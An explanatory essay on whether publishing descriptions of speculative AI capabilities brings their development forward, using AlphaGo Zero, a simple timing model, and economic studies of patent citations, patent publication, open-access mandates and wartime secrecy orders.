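# Does openly describing speculative AI capabilities speed up their development?

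## What would it mean for a description to speed up a technology?

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes work out how to build a dangerous capability before anyone has built it. For example, a researcher might have a concrete design for a harmful AI system that specifies which components it needs, how to train them, and why the combination should work. As far as the researcher knows, nobody else has thought of it. Publishing the design would let other people check the reasoning and start on defences, but someone might also use it to build the system. The researcher can publish, keep quiet, or do something in between, such as describing the danger in general terms and leaving out the method.

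The usual name for this kind of danger, "information hazard", comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A speculative design that would never work is therefore not an information hazard in this sense, but the researcher usually cannot tell in advance whether a design will work.

The usual worry, that publishing a description of a capability speeds up its development, is hard to test because any published idea that people later use looks as if it sped something up. The online post *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* gives the discovery of oxygen as an example. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. The discovery had an enormous influence on chemistry, but without Scheele it would have come only about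 two years later. The post contrasts this with the work of the logician Richard Montague, who applied tools from logic to the study of meaning in language and may have been decades ahead of anyone else. The wide use of an idea therefore doesn't show how much later it would have arrived without the person who first had it.

Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier a capability arrives because someone published a description of it. Without that description, someone else would often have reached the same idea later on their own, which is called independent discovery.

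### Five levels of concreteness

A "description" can be anything from one sentence to a program that runs. The game of Go makes a harmless example. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. It had learned partly from records of human games. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had not. Public knowledge about that successor can sit at any of five levels:

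1. Naming a goal. Someone writes that a program might learn to play Go better than any human without studying human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the general form of this goal, superhuman performance with no human input, as a long-standing ambition of AI research. A reader learns what to aim at and nothing about how to get there.
2. Showing that it is possible. DeepMind reports that AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Had the report stopped there, rivals would still have learned that the goal was within reach. Such a report is an existence proof: public evidence that someone can do a thing, with or without an account of how.
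3. Giving a design. DeepMind's paper explains the method. A neural network suggests moves and judges positions, a search procedure uses its output to look ahead, and the network trains on games that the program plays against itself.
4. Giving working details or code. One week after the announcement the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, a free program that follows the paper closely.
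5. Releasing the finished system. The playing strength of such a program lies in its weights, the numbers that the network learns during training. DeepMind released neither its weights nor its source code. With both in public, the cost of replicating the results would have dropped by several orders of magnitude, according to Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*.

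At some point on this scale a description becomes an enabling disclosure, one complete enough for a skilled reader to build what it describes without further invention. The AlphaGo Zero paper was probably close to that for Pascutto, who had already written a strong Go program, but it would not have been for most people. Part of the difference is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and written descriptions do not convey.

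Each level helps a different reader. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe similar levels for AI research, from basic insights through detailed results, code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. They argue that a new scientific insight is worth most to highly capable groups that had narrowly failed to find it themselves. Those groups could write the code themselves from the paper, so released code mainly helps less skilled groups. Weights mainly help those who cannot afford to train the model.

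An author can also pick a level on purpose. The *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), which RAND's Meselson Center developed for such decisions in biology, gives the example of a study of intermediate risk and recommends publishing the results without the method or the sensitive data. This amounts to stopping at level two.

The first three levels are the main subject here, because at levels four and five someone has already done much of the building. Speculative capabilities fit the scale a little awkwardly because nobody has built them, so a researcher cannot demonstrate them. The researcher can offer a goal, an argument that the goal is feasible, and a design that may or may not work. A reader then gets level three without the reassurance of level two, and has to decide whether to spend money on an untested idea.

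### A simple model of the gain

Developing a capability takes an idea, computing power, data, skilled people and money. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes machine learning as computing power executing algorithms that learn from data. In those terms, a published design supplies all or part of the algorithm, but the reader still has to find the other inputs.

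Suppose that someone can build the capability as soon as the idea and the inputs are both ready. Without publication, the build date is the later of two dates: when someone discovers the idea independently, and when the inputs become available. With publication, the publication date takes the place of the discovery date. The difference is the gain in time:

gain = max(independent idea date, input date) − max(publication date, input date)

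Suppose a researcher publishes an idea in 2026 that somebody else would have had in 2029. Whether publication brings the technology forward by three years depends on the other inputs needed to build it.

| Inputs ready | Built without publication | Built with publication | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2029 | 2026 | 3 years |
| 2028 | 2029 | 2028 | 1 year |
| 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | none |

In the middle row, builders can't use the published idea for two years because they are waiting for, say, cheaper computing. In the last row, publication makes no difference because the independent discoverer would have found the idea before anyone could use it. Publication can speed up the technology by at most three years here, and each year that builders wait for inputs after 2026 reduces that by a year.

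The Go programs are an example of having the idea but lacking the inputs. Pascutto had working code within a week, but estimated in the documentation for Leela Zero that recomputing the missing weights would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware, so the project asked volunteers to pool their machines. A sister project did the same for chess, using the more general system that DeepMind described later in 2017. DeepMind had trained its chess program in nine hours on its own specialised hardware. Tanksley and Wunsch recount that the volunteers needed several months to bring theirs to grandmaster strength.

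So far the model assumes that someone acts on the publication. A capable builder has to come across the design, believe it and choose it over other projects. If the chance of that is 30%, the expected gain in the middle row falls from one year to about 0.3 years, a little under four months. (That is an average over a 30% chance of a full year and a 70% chance of nothing.)

Because the dates are uncertain, putting a best guess into the formula can mislead. Suppose the inputs are equally likely to be ready in 2026, 2028 or 2030. The average date is 2028, which gives a gain of one year. But the gains in the three cases are three years, one year and zero, which average about 1.3 years. A modest chance that the inputs are already available can account for most of the expected acceleration.

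The hardest date to estimate is when someone else would have discovered the idea independently. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, collected advice on information hazards that includes a check on "counterfactual rarity", meaning how many other people already have the information or soon will. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote on how to set research priorities, offers a way to quantify something similar. He points out that if a piece of research isn't done now, somebody usually does it later. In his model, if a field is spending R dollars a year on a problem when it solves it, one extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years. By that arithmetic, a published design that saves $2 million worth of searching brings the idea forward by about ten weeks in a field that spends $10 million a year, and by two years in a field that spends $1 million. Publishing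 the same idea should therefore speed up a crowded field less than a neglected one, if spending is a fair measure of how much searching a field does.

Publication can also speed up some builders more than others. Suppose a large laboratory already has the inputs and would have the idea in 2027, but would keep its work secret. A small group could afford the inputs by 2029 but would not have the idea until 2033. Publishing the idea in 2026 would bring the capability's first appearance forward by one year, from 2027 to 2026, and the small group's version forward by four, from 2033 to 2029. The one-year change matters to someone who fears the capability's existence, and the four-year change to someone who fears that it will spread to reckless people. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who gain the most from publication, those capable enough to apply the knowledge but not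 to discover it themselves. They warn against judging a publication only by what it gives the most capable wrongdoers, who may need it least.

Shevlane and Dafoe also object to the common argument that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Suppose five groups hold the same design and each expects another to publish within a month. Each can truthfully say that its own paper speeds things up by a month at most, yet if all five had kept quiet, the design might have stayed unknown to others until 2029. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers leave this consideration out of the decision and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The formula works for both a single author's decision and a field-wide rule, but the independent idea date should take account of publication by others only in the first case.

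### What the model leaves out

The formula holds the input date fixed, but a description can attract money and people, and the inputs then arrive sooner. In the last row of the table, inputs are ready in 2030 and the gain is zero. If publication excited investors enough to bring the inputs forward to 2029, builders would finish in 2029 instead of 2030, and the gain would be a year. Cotton-Barratt makes the same simplification in his own model, where other people's funding does not respond to the work. He notes that this could fail in either direction, because others may conclude from early work that the area is worthwhile, or that it needs less of their money.

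Demonstrations seem especially likely to attract funds. Largely in response to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, the South Korean president announced plans to invest about $860 million in AI by 2020, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. A design on paper has no such spectacle, so it may well attract less money.

A design can also change which inputs a builder needs. The first AlphaGo learned from hundreds of thousands of games between strong human players, and Tanksley and Wunsch report that attempts to replicate it failed, in part because outsiders struggled to get that much data. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, so publishing its design gave outsiders a method that didn't require that data.

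A spillover is economists' term for the benefit that one party's research brings to others who did not fund it. Spillovers are the standard argument for open science, and also the reason people fear openness about dangerous capabilities. They can pass from one invention to the next. A comment under the online discussion *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* describes a hypothetical case where important discoveries must come in a fixed order, so making one a year early brings all the later ones forward too. A small acceleration would then matter much more than the formula suggests, but only if a lack of ideas holds up each later step. If the next step has to wait for computing power anyway, the head start is lost, as in the table.

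Defenders can read the same publication. Suppose that without publication the capability arrives in 2029 and a working defence in 2031, and that with publication they arrive in 2028 and 2029. The capability then comes a year sooner, but the period without a defence shrinks from two years to one. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether this happens depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Acceleration is therefore only part of the harm or benefit of publishing, though it is the part that people who argue for silence usually have in mind.

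A description can also change where people direct their effort. Bostrom points out that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, and that drawing attention to the most potent ones shortens the search, even when the ideas are already public. A description can also delay a capability if it leads builders to a dead end when they would otherwise have tried a better route. The formula cannot represent this delay, because its gain is never negative when publication comes before independent discovery.

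Publication can also redirect effort through patent law. A published design becomes part of the prior art, the public material that a patent office may count against the novelty of a claimed invention. Companies that can no longer patent the design may invest elsewhere, while companies that had feared someone else's patent may now feel free to start work on it.

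## How closely do patents follow published science?

Patents cite many scientific papers as prior art. Economists collect millions of these patent-to-paper citations as rough evidence that knowledge has passed from science to technology, and the US government counts them as a sign of technology transfer in the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026). If published descriptions often speed up the development of technologies, patents are one of the few places where evidence of the effect might be found.

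### What a citation in a patent is for

Scholars cite papers to show what their work builds on. Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat (2019) explain in *In-Text Patent Citations* that patent citations, by contrast, have legal purposes, which differ between a patent's front page and the text describing the invention.

Front-page citations come from a duty of disclosure. Everyone involved in a US application, including the attorneys, must tell the patent office about any publication they know of that bears on whether the invention is new and non-obvious. Withholding one can make the patent unenforceable. Patent examiners can add more citations, but they supply only about 5% of front-page citations to academic articles, compared with nearly half of those to other patents. According to *Discoverability matters* (2026), some researchers treat the examiners' additions as noise unrelated to the inventor's thinking,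 while others find that they identify closely related prior art.

The duty to disclose doesn't cover much of what helps an inventor. Bryan and colleagues point out that inventors don't have to list the tools they used, the information that kept them away from a dead end, or the research that suggested an unmet need. A speculative description of a capability mostly offers similar help, such as a goal or a reason to try one approach before another, so it could bring an invention forward by years without being cited on the patent's front page.

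Because of this duty, patents also cite papers that didn't contribute to the invention. Inventors must list relevant work even if they learn of it long after finishing the invention. If someone reached an idea independently in 2028 and then heard from an attorney about a 2026 paper describing something close to it, the patent would have to cite that paper.

The body of the patent must contain enough detail for someone skilled in the field to make and use the invention, which is the legal version of an enabling disclosure. Inventors often provide some of this detail by citing published research. A patent on a cancer drug, for example, might cite the paper whose technique the researchers used to give mice tumours instead of describing the technique again. Inventors tend to write much of this text themselves, so it should be a better guide to what they used.

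Bryan and colleagues compared citations in the text of biotechnology patents with those on the front page, using patents that came out of the same research as a journal article. The article's bibliography gives a fair idea of what the researchers had read. Works from that bibliography appeared 68% to 138% more often in the patent's text than on its front page. In-text citations were also more common in the patents of firms whose research managers reported relying more on public research.

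References in the text of a patent are harder to collect than those on its front page. The front page gives each reference its own line, which software can match against a database of papers. The text has no bibliography, and references appear mid-sentence, sometimes misspelled or as brief as "Doyle and Doyle (1987)". Bryan and colleagues wrote a program that searched patents for references to about 3.4 million articles from 244 prominent journals. It found 1.6 million citations on front pages and 1.2 million in the text. Only 24% of the front-page citations also appeared in the text of the same patent. Because only 31% of the in-text citations also appeared on the front page, a search of front pages alone misses most of the references that inventors wrote into their descriptions.

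The citations on a patent's front page probably also include a good deal of marginal material. In *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to score how similar a patent is to a paper. They found that cited papers tend to be less related to the patent in jurisdictions with a strong duty of disclosure, such as the United States and Israel.

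### Counting the steps from paper to patent

The best-known study of the whole citation network between patents and papers is *The Dual Frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University. They used the citations on patents' front pages to link 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research papers, and measured how far each document is from the boundary between science and technology.

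Clancy's *How useful is science* describes a patent's distance as the number of links in the shortest citation chain back to a paper. A paper's distance is the number of links in the shortest chain forward to a patent. Suppose a mathematician publishes paper A in 2005. In 2010 a computer scientist publishes paper B, which cites A. In 2016 a company files patent P, which cites B, and in 2020 another company files patent Q, which cites P but no papers.

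| Document | Shortest route across the boundary | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Paper A | B cites A, and P cites B | 2 |
| Paper B | P cites B | 1 |
| Patent P | P cites B | 1 |
| Patent Q | Q cites P, and P cites B | 2 |

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 61% of patents link back to at least one research article and that about 80% of cited articles link forward to at least one patent. The second figure excludes articles that were never cited, according to Kellogg Insight. Linked patents and articles are typically two to four citation steps apart.

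Patents and published science are closer in computing than in most fields. Artificial intelligence is among the patent classes closest to science, and computer science is among the research fields closest to patents. Mathematics is the research field furthest from patents.

The headline percentages include citation chains of any length, so it is easy to read too much into them. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, a later study of 7.7 million US patents by Arts and Melluso, found that only 22% cite a scientific paper directly. Bryan and colleagues found that patents had cited only about 10% of the journal articles they checked. The share was nearly 16% for articles published in 2000, which had had more time to be cited.

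The individual links in a long citation chain are also often weak. Arts and Melluso mention a survey of about 380 US inventors in which roughly half of the citations from one patent to another reflected no flow of knowledge. In a separate survey, academics judged that more than half of the papers they had cited had influenced them only slightly. The chain from paper A to patent Q has three links. If each link has an independent 50% chance of having carried something that mattered, all three did so in only one case out of eight. A single chain is therefore weak evidence that the science in paper A reached patent Q, although it could have done so by another route, since real patents sit on many chains at once.

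Still, the distances carry some information. Clancy reports that Watzinger and Schnitzer, using the same measure, found that patents closer to science tend to be more valuable. That would be hard to explain if the citations were meaningless, though the reason could be that firms with strong research staff both read more papers and make better inventions.

### Delays in computing

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, traced about 70,000 patent citations to research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Patents cited 20.1% of the papers from four leading conferences in that field, compared with 9.7% for leading venues in science overall and 11% for research on language processing. The gap between paper and patent averaged 10.5 years and was growing. By the time patents cited a paper, academics had mostly stopped citing it.

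Patents cited some kinds of paper far more often than others. Over a twenty-year period, they cited 60% to 80% of papers from the conference on user interface software. Work on interaction and input techniques was especially likely to be cited, unlike theory and social research. This may be because a concrete design (level three or four on the scale of concreteness) is more useful to an inventor than a general account, but the same pattern would also appear if interface techniques were simply easier to patent.

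These delays measure how old papers are when patents cite them, not how long it takes before anyone uses a paper. Suppose patents filed in 2002, 2010 and 2021 all cite a paper from 2000. The average delay is 11 years, but the first use came within two. The first use is usually the one that matters for counterfactual acceleration, and the average over all uses can be much longer. The average also tends to lengthen as a field gets older. The largest human-computer interaction conference began in 1982, so no patent could cite a twenty-year-old paper from it until 2002.

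Other studies give broadly similar ages. Rose and colleagues found a median of 8 years for European patents that cite at least five papers, and Arts and Melluso found an average of 10 years for US patents. The studies also measure age to different dates, since Arts and Melluso count to the patent's filing and Rose and colleagues count to its publication.

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, compared how long ideas from AI research took to reach patents and code repositories, where programmers share software. They started with about 175,000 papers on AI and related subjects from 2015 to 2022 and used a language model to select the 1,747 (1%) whose abstracts best matched keywords such as fairness, explainability and privacy. Ideas from these papers took up to 8 years to reach patents but only about 1 year to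 reach code repositories.

Eight years is close to the longest delay the study could have recorded, since its papers start in 2015 and its patents stop in 2022. The one-year figure includes some repositories that contain the authors' own code, which shows that the authors got the method working but is weak evidence about outsiders. Even so, the difference between the two figures is large. The Go program Leela Zero followed DeepMind's paper within a week, which patents alone would not have shown.

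### Why patents are a slow gauge for AI

Some of the slowness is administrative. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months after filing, and examination often takes longer. *Science & Engineering Indicators* counts citations over an 11-year window, which suits drugs or materials better than AI, where eleven years ago AlphaGo had not yet played Lee Sedol. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research* (2026), a study of biotechnology, still describes patent-to-paper citation as the most widely adopted approach, but suggests that text-based methods might detect a paper's relevance to technology before any patent cites it.

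A bigger problem is that many important developers barely use patents. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports that patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, up 83% in three years. Samsung filed 682 US applications for AI patents that year and Google filed 671. OpenAI filed 27 and Anthropic 7, although both make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI held no AI patents. IFI CLAIMS says some companies rely more on trade secrets.

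This distorts the picture of who learns from whom. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found from cross-border citations that Chinese AI inventors rely more on frontier knowledge from the United States than American inventors do on frontier knowledge from China. That is useful to know about companies that file patents, but DeepSeek can't appear in such figures, however much its engineers have learned from American papers. Someone building a harmful capability in secret, the reader a cautious author worries about most, has even less reason to file a patent.

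Averages across all fields are not much help, because they largely reflect biology and medicine. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports in its *Washington Update* that 57% of US patent citations to American academic research go to biological, biomedical and health articles.

### How often citations get it wrong

Patent citations can overstate or understate how much inventors relied on published science. Arts and Melluso summarise surveys in which inventors said that roughly 50% to 70% of the papers their patents cited had not been important to the invention. In other surveys, 30% to 65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on science cited no papers. Some of the papers described as not important may still have provided background. Cao and colleagues describe interviews with 36 inventors, who rated 44% of citations as important or very important and another 34% as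 background.

To find uses of science that citations miss, Arts and Melluso searched the full text of US patents granted since 1976 for 27 million noun phrases from scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody". If a phrase first appeared in a paper and later in a patent, they counted the patent as relying on that idea. They then picked out cases in which an inventor almost certainly knew the original paper, and checked whether the patent cited it.

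| Evidence that an inventor knew the paper | Cases | Patent cites the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Had cited it in an earlier patent | 764,835 | 56% |
| Had cited it in an earlier paper | 343,080 | 26% |
| Had co-written it | 180,943 | 36% |

The last row is the most striking, since inventors almost certainly know about their own papers. For example, the scientists who discovered adiponectin, a hormone involved in diabetes, did not cite their own discovery in their first patent on it. Patents were more likely to cite the source when it was recent and close to the patent's subject, as we would expect if citations are meant to mark legal boundaries.

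The text-based measure probably errs the other way. By its count, 96% of patents reuse at least one scientific idea, as do 95% of the patents that cite no papers. But the average reused idea is 46 years old. An inventor who writes "polypropylene" depends on somebody having discovered it, but most likely learned the word from a textbook or a supplier. If the original paper had appeared a year later, today's patent would have been filed at almost the same time. The method is good at showing that technology depends on science in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular publication made a difference to a particular inventor.

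Phrases that occur in both papers and patents help show the direction of influence. Of these phrases, 43% appeared in a patent first. For example, the name of interleukin-7, an immune-system protein, first appeared in a 1988 patent by the company Immunex, and 997 scientific papers have used it since. Citations seldom show influence from patents to papers because papers rarely cite patents, according to earlier large-scale work described in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026).

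Ideas also reach patents without anyone reading a paper. Arts and Melluso found that patents reusing an idea were 57 times as likely as comparable patents to have an author of the original paper among their inventors. This overlap seems especially common in AI. ITIF's *27 percent of inventors who have earned AI patents have also published* (2020) reports a study by Kazuyuki Motohashi in which 27% of AI patents had an inventor who had also published an academic AI paper, compared with less than 10% of patents in general. AI patents may be so closely linked to science partly because the same people produce both. In those cases, the inventor would have had the idea even if the paper had never been published.

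### The same citation from different histories

A patent can carry the same citation to a paper whether or not the paper sped up the invention. Suppose a researcher publishes a design in 2026, and a company files a patent citing it in 2030. The company's engineers may have had no such idea until they read the design and built on it. Publication then brought the invention forward, though the patent doesn't show by how much. But the engineers may instead have had the idea independently in 2028 and heard of the paper from their attorney. Or they may have read the design at once but had to wait until 2030 for cheap enough chips, by which time they would have thought of it anyway. In either of these cases, publication did not speed up the invention.

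Collecting more citations doesn't solve this, because a third factor can increase both papers and patents. When computing gets cheaper, researchers write more papers about neural networks and companies file more patents on them. The patents then cite the papers, even if the companies would have done the same work without them. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) cites earlier researchers who advise against treating citations as clear signs that knowledge passed directly from research to a patented technology.

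Citations don't show what inventors would have done if the paper describing a design had not appeared. The National Science Board describes this kind of comparison, called counterfactual analysis, for public research spending, where the baseline is the activity that would exist without the spending. Making the comparison for a published design requires cases in which the time when people could read about the idea depended on something other than its promise, such as an open-access mandate or a change in patent law.

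## Does earlier or wider disclosure cause more invention?

Economists have used several changes in law or policy to test whether earlier or easier access to descriptions of inventions leads to more follow-on invention, meaning later invention that builds on earlier work. Each change is a natural experiment because it affected some cases and not others, and the unaffected cases suggest what would have happened without it. Economists mostly measure follow-on invention by counting patent citations, which introduces errors.

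### Publishing patent applications sooner

The US patent office used to publish an application only when it granted the patent, so failed applications stayed secret. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Most other countries already did this. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the idea, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions. Applicants could still opt out by giving up patent protection abroad, and about 9% of successful applicants did.

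A simple comparison of patents before and after the law would mix up its effects with those of the dot-com crash, which happened at about the same time. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) instead compares US applications with their European "twins", which are applications for the same invention at the European Patent Office. That office had published applications at 18 months since 1977. The paper uses 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 that had a European twin, and measures how the difference between the twins changed when the US law took effect. The quality of the invention affects both twins, so it can't explain a change in the difference between them.

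After the law, the US patents gained 14.7% more citations from other inventors over the ten years following publication, relative to their twins. The gain was 5.7% over the first five years, and citations fell slightly over the first three.

The more relevant result for counterfactual acceleration is how long a patent waited for its citations, counting from its own filing date to the filing dates of the patents that cited it. Hegde and colleagues report that this wait fell by 25% to 29%. Multiplying those percentages by the average waits in their sample gives a rough figure in months:

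| Citations | Average wait | Reduction | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36.8 months | 25% | 9 months |
| First three | 39.9 months | 29% | 12 months |
| First five | 41.9 months | 29% | 12 months |
| First seven | 43.7 months | 27% | 12 months |

These savings are probably a little too high, because the reported percentages are differences in logarithms. Converting them to exact percentages gives reductions of 22% to 25%, or about 8 to 11 months. The average waits also cover patents from both before and after the law, so all of these figures are approximate.

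Hegde and colleagues say that the law brought publication forward by about two years on average, so a saving of 9 to 12 months works out to five or six months for each year of earlier disclosure. But they also report that before the law, the patent office took an average of 31 months to grant the patents in their sample, which is only 13 months longer than the new 18-month limit. The true average gain is somewhat more than 13 months, because patents granted within 18 months should count as zero. If 13 months is nearer the truth, each year of earlier disclosure saved roughly nine to eleven months.

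The raw averages, without the European comparison, show a smaller change. The wait for a first citation fell by three or four months, from 30–33 months to 27–29 months.

A more basic problem with reading any of these figures as acceleration is that earlier publication can shorten the recorded wait for a first citation without speeding up invention. For example, a company might file a patent on an improvement 24 months after the original application, whichever law applied. Under the old law, the original is still secret at that point, so the company can't cite it. An examiner might add the citation later, but otherwise the first citation may come from another patent at month 36. Under the new law, the company cites the original at month 24, so the recorded wait is a year shorter. Hegde and colleagues deliberately kept the change in publication dates in their measure, so some of the 9 to 12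 months probably reflects earlier citation and not earlier invention.

The use of twins, however, may understate the effect of making a secret invention public. The European office had already published every one of these inventions at 18 months, usually in English, so the comparison measures only the added effect of a second publication in the United States. In a comparison using Japanese twins, whose text was harder for foreigners to read, the wait for a first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins in the same kind of model.

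Citations to the European twins didn't fall, which suggests that the effect of publishing a second time didn't come just from inventors and attorneys citing the American document instead of the European one. The law also had no effect on citations to patents that the US office had granted within 18 months, for which it changed nothing. Both checks make it more likely that the law spread knowledge, though the size of its effect on the timing of inventions remains quite uncertain.

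The law also seems to have reduced duplicated work. Hegde and colleagues used the patent office's technical categories to compare each patent with those that other inventors filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. Patents became about 12% more similar to their moderately distant neighbours at the median, and about 2% less similar to their nearest ones. This would fit with inventors borrowing from newly published work but giving up on projects that it had already covered. The evidence for less duplication is weaker than the evidence for borrowing, because the drop among near neighbours didn't appear when the economists compared the text of patents instead of their categories.

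Companies also raised their research spending, relative to others, in fields where the patent office had been slowest and the law therefore brought publication forward the most. A company with 16 months' more exposure raised its spending by about 4%. The simple model of acceleration leaves out this effect because it holds inputs such as research spending fixed.

### Making patents and papers easier to read

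Published information can still be hard to get. Before the internet, an American inventor who wanted to search the full collection of patents had to travel to the patent office near Washington or to one of a few designated libraries. There were only 20 of these libraries in 1975. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state, which it achieved in 1997.

*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared patenting around the new patent libraries with patenting around other libraries in the same state that already held federal government documents but had not become patent libraries. Patenting within 15 miles of a new patent library rose by 8% to 20% relative to the comparison areas. The paper's preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, which is about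 as far as someone might commute.

The details suggest that people were learning from the patents. The increase was largest in chemistry, where earlier surveys had found that patents contain specific, useful information and that inventors read them. Most of the extra patents used words that were new to the region but already in use elsewhere in the country. Patents without such words showed no significant increase. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if the libraries had merely been good places for inventors to meet.

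The main doubt is that libraries applied to join, and some librarians might have applied because they expected local invention to take off. Furman and colleagues can't exclude this, but patenting in the two groups of areas had been similar before the openings, so those librarians would have had to predict the right year. Patent libraries also had to train staff to help the public search earlier patents. This help may have led people to patent inventions they would have made anyway, which would explain some of the effect. And a local increase may not be a national one. If an inventor in Nevada patents something in 1985 that someone in Ohio would have patented in 1986, the library has raised Nevada's count by one but brought the invention forward by only a year.

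A similar change happened to scientific papers in 2008, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, required the papers it funded to be free online. *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention* (Bryan and Ozcan, 2021) found that this mandate raised the freely available share of NIH-funded papers by 50 percentage points, and that patents then cited NIH-funded research in their text 12% to 27% more often. Because the mandate changed access to only about half the papers, the increase for those papers would be about twice as large, at 24% to 54%, if they accounted for the whole effect.

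Patent citations didn't change in the comparison groups, which were research without NIH funding and funded papers in journals that the mandate didn't affect. Those citations should have fallen if inventors had just replaced papers they couldn't read with free ones. Citations from academic papers didn't change either, presumably because most academics already had access through their universities.

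In October 2014, the US Department of Energy introduced a similar rule for its 17 National Laboratories, allowing papers to stay behind a paywall for up to 12 months. In *The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development*, Probst, Lohmann and colleagues (2023) used a set of more than 300,000 papers from 20 journals to compare the laboratories' papers with others. Citations to the laboratories' papers in the text of patents rose by 42%. The increase came from patent holders with small portfolios, whose citations rose by 49%, while those with large portfolios showed no detectable change. Neither citations on the front pages of patents nor academic citations changed significantly.

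The 42% looks too large for free access alone to explain. According to Probst and colleagues, the mandate raised the chance that a paper was free to read by only about 17 percentage points, mostly because authors deposited their own copies. For that change to raise average patent citations by 42%, each newly free paper would have needed roughly three times as many as before. This is possible, since the department's own website may have made the papers easier to find as well as free. But citations to the laboratories' papers also rose, though not significantly, in journals that were already free, where the mandate should have made no difference. The laboratories may have been moving towards more practical research at the same time. The NIH estimate therefore seems the better guide to the effect of free access.

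Other evidence of this kind is scarce. *The economic impact of open science*, a literature review, found very few studies with robust quantitative evidence on how open access affects innovation.

### Keeping inventions secret

Secrecy orders allow a test of the opposite case, in which disclosure is delayed. In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. Offenders could eventually face two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the Second World War, covering about one in 25 patents filed. Radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber were among the most affected fields. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

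Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, relied on differences in how long secrecy lasted. Because the orders all ended at the same time, they delayed publication by about two and a half years for a patent filed in 1940, but by almost nothing for one filed in 1945. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, then checked whether the secret ones did worse in filing years with longer delays.

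Across all patents, longer secrecy had no detectable effect on whether a patent was ever cited. An effect appeared only for inventors who were not contractors of the government's wartime research agency. For these inventors, the chance that a secret patent was ever cited was about 13 percentage points higher for 1945 filings than for 1940 filings, relative to comparable patents. On average, 86% of all their patents were cited. Contractors could get permission to show secret inventions to military suppliers, which may be why their patents showed no effect. Still, the result warrants some caution because it holds in only one group.

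Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by patents filed three or four years after them, but the difference faded among patents filed later. Gross calls this gap a lost generation of inventions. It suggests that secrecy reduced follow-on work temporarily and that people didn't forget the ideas for good. However, the US patent office only began printing citations in 1947, so the data miss inventions that cited these patents during the war.

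Gross also found unusually direct evidence about when products came to market. He searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. In 1944 and 1946 almost none of the terms from secret patents did, but by 1949 there was no significant difference. The evidence covers only one company, and other products may have served the same purposes in the meantime, but secrecy seems to have delayed products by a few years at most.

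Secrecy orders also discouraged invention by the people who already knew the secrets. Until at least 1960, companies and inventors with many secret patents in a field were less likely to keep patenting in it. They had lost the chance to sell or license their inventions during the war, and some may have decided that the field wasn't worth the risk.

Gross tested whether the secrecy orders kept the technology out of public view by following about 1,100 words that first entered patent titles during the war. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in print than words from other patents. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, both in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. Military classification of research was also loosening as the war ended, which could have caused some of the jump. But words from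 patents that officials had considered for secrecy and then released showed no similar jump in the books. The orders probably did keep the ideas out of print, but this evidence doesn't cover what foreign governments learned from spies.

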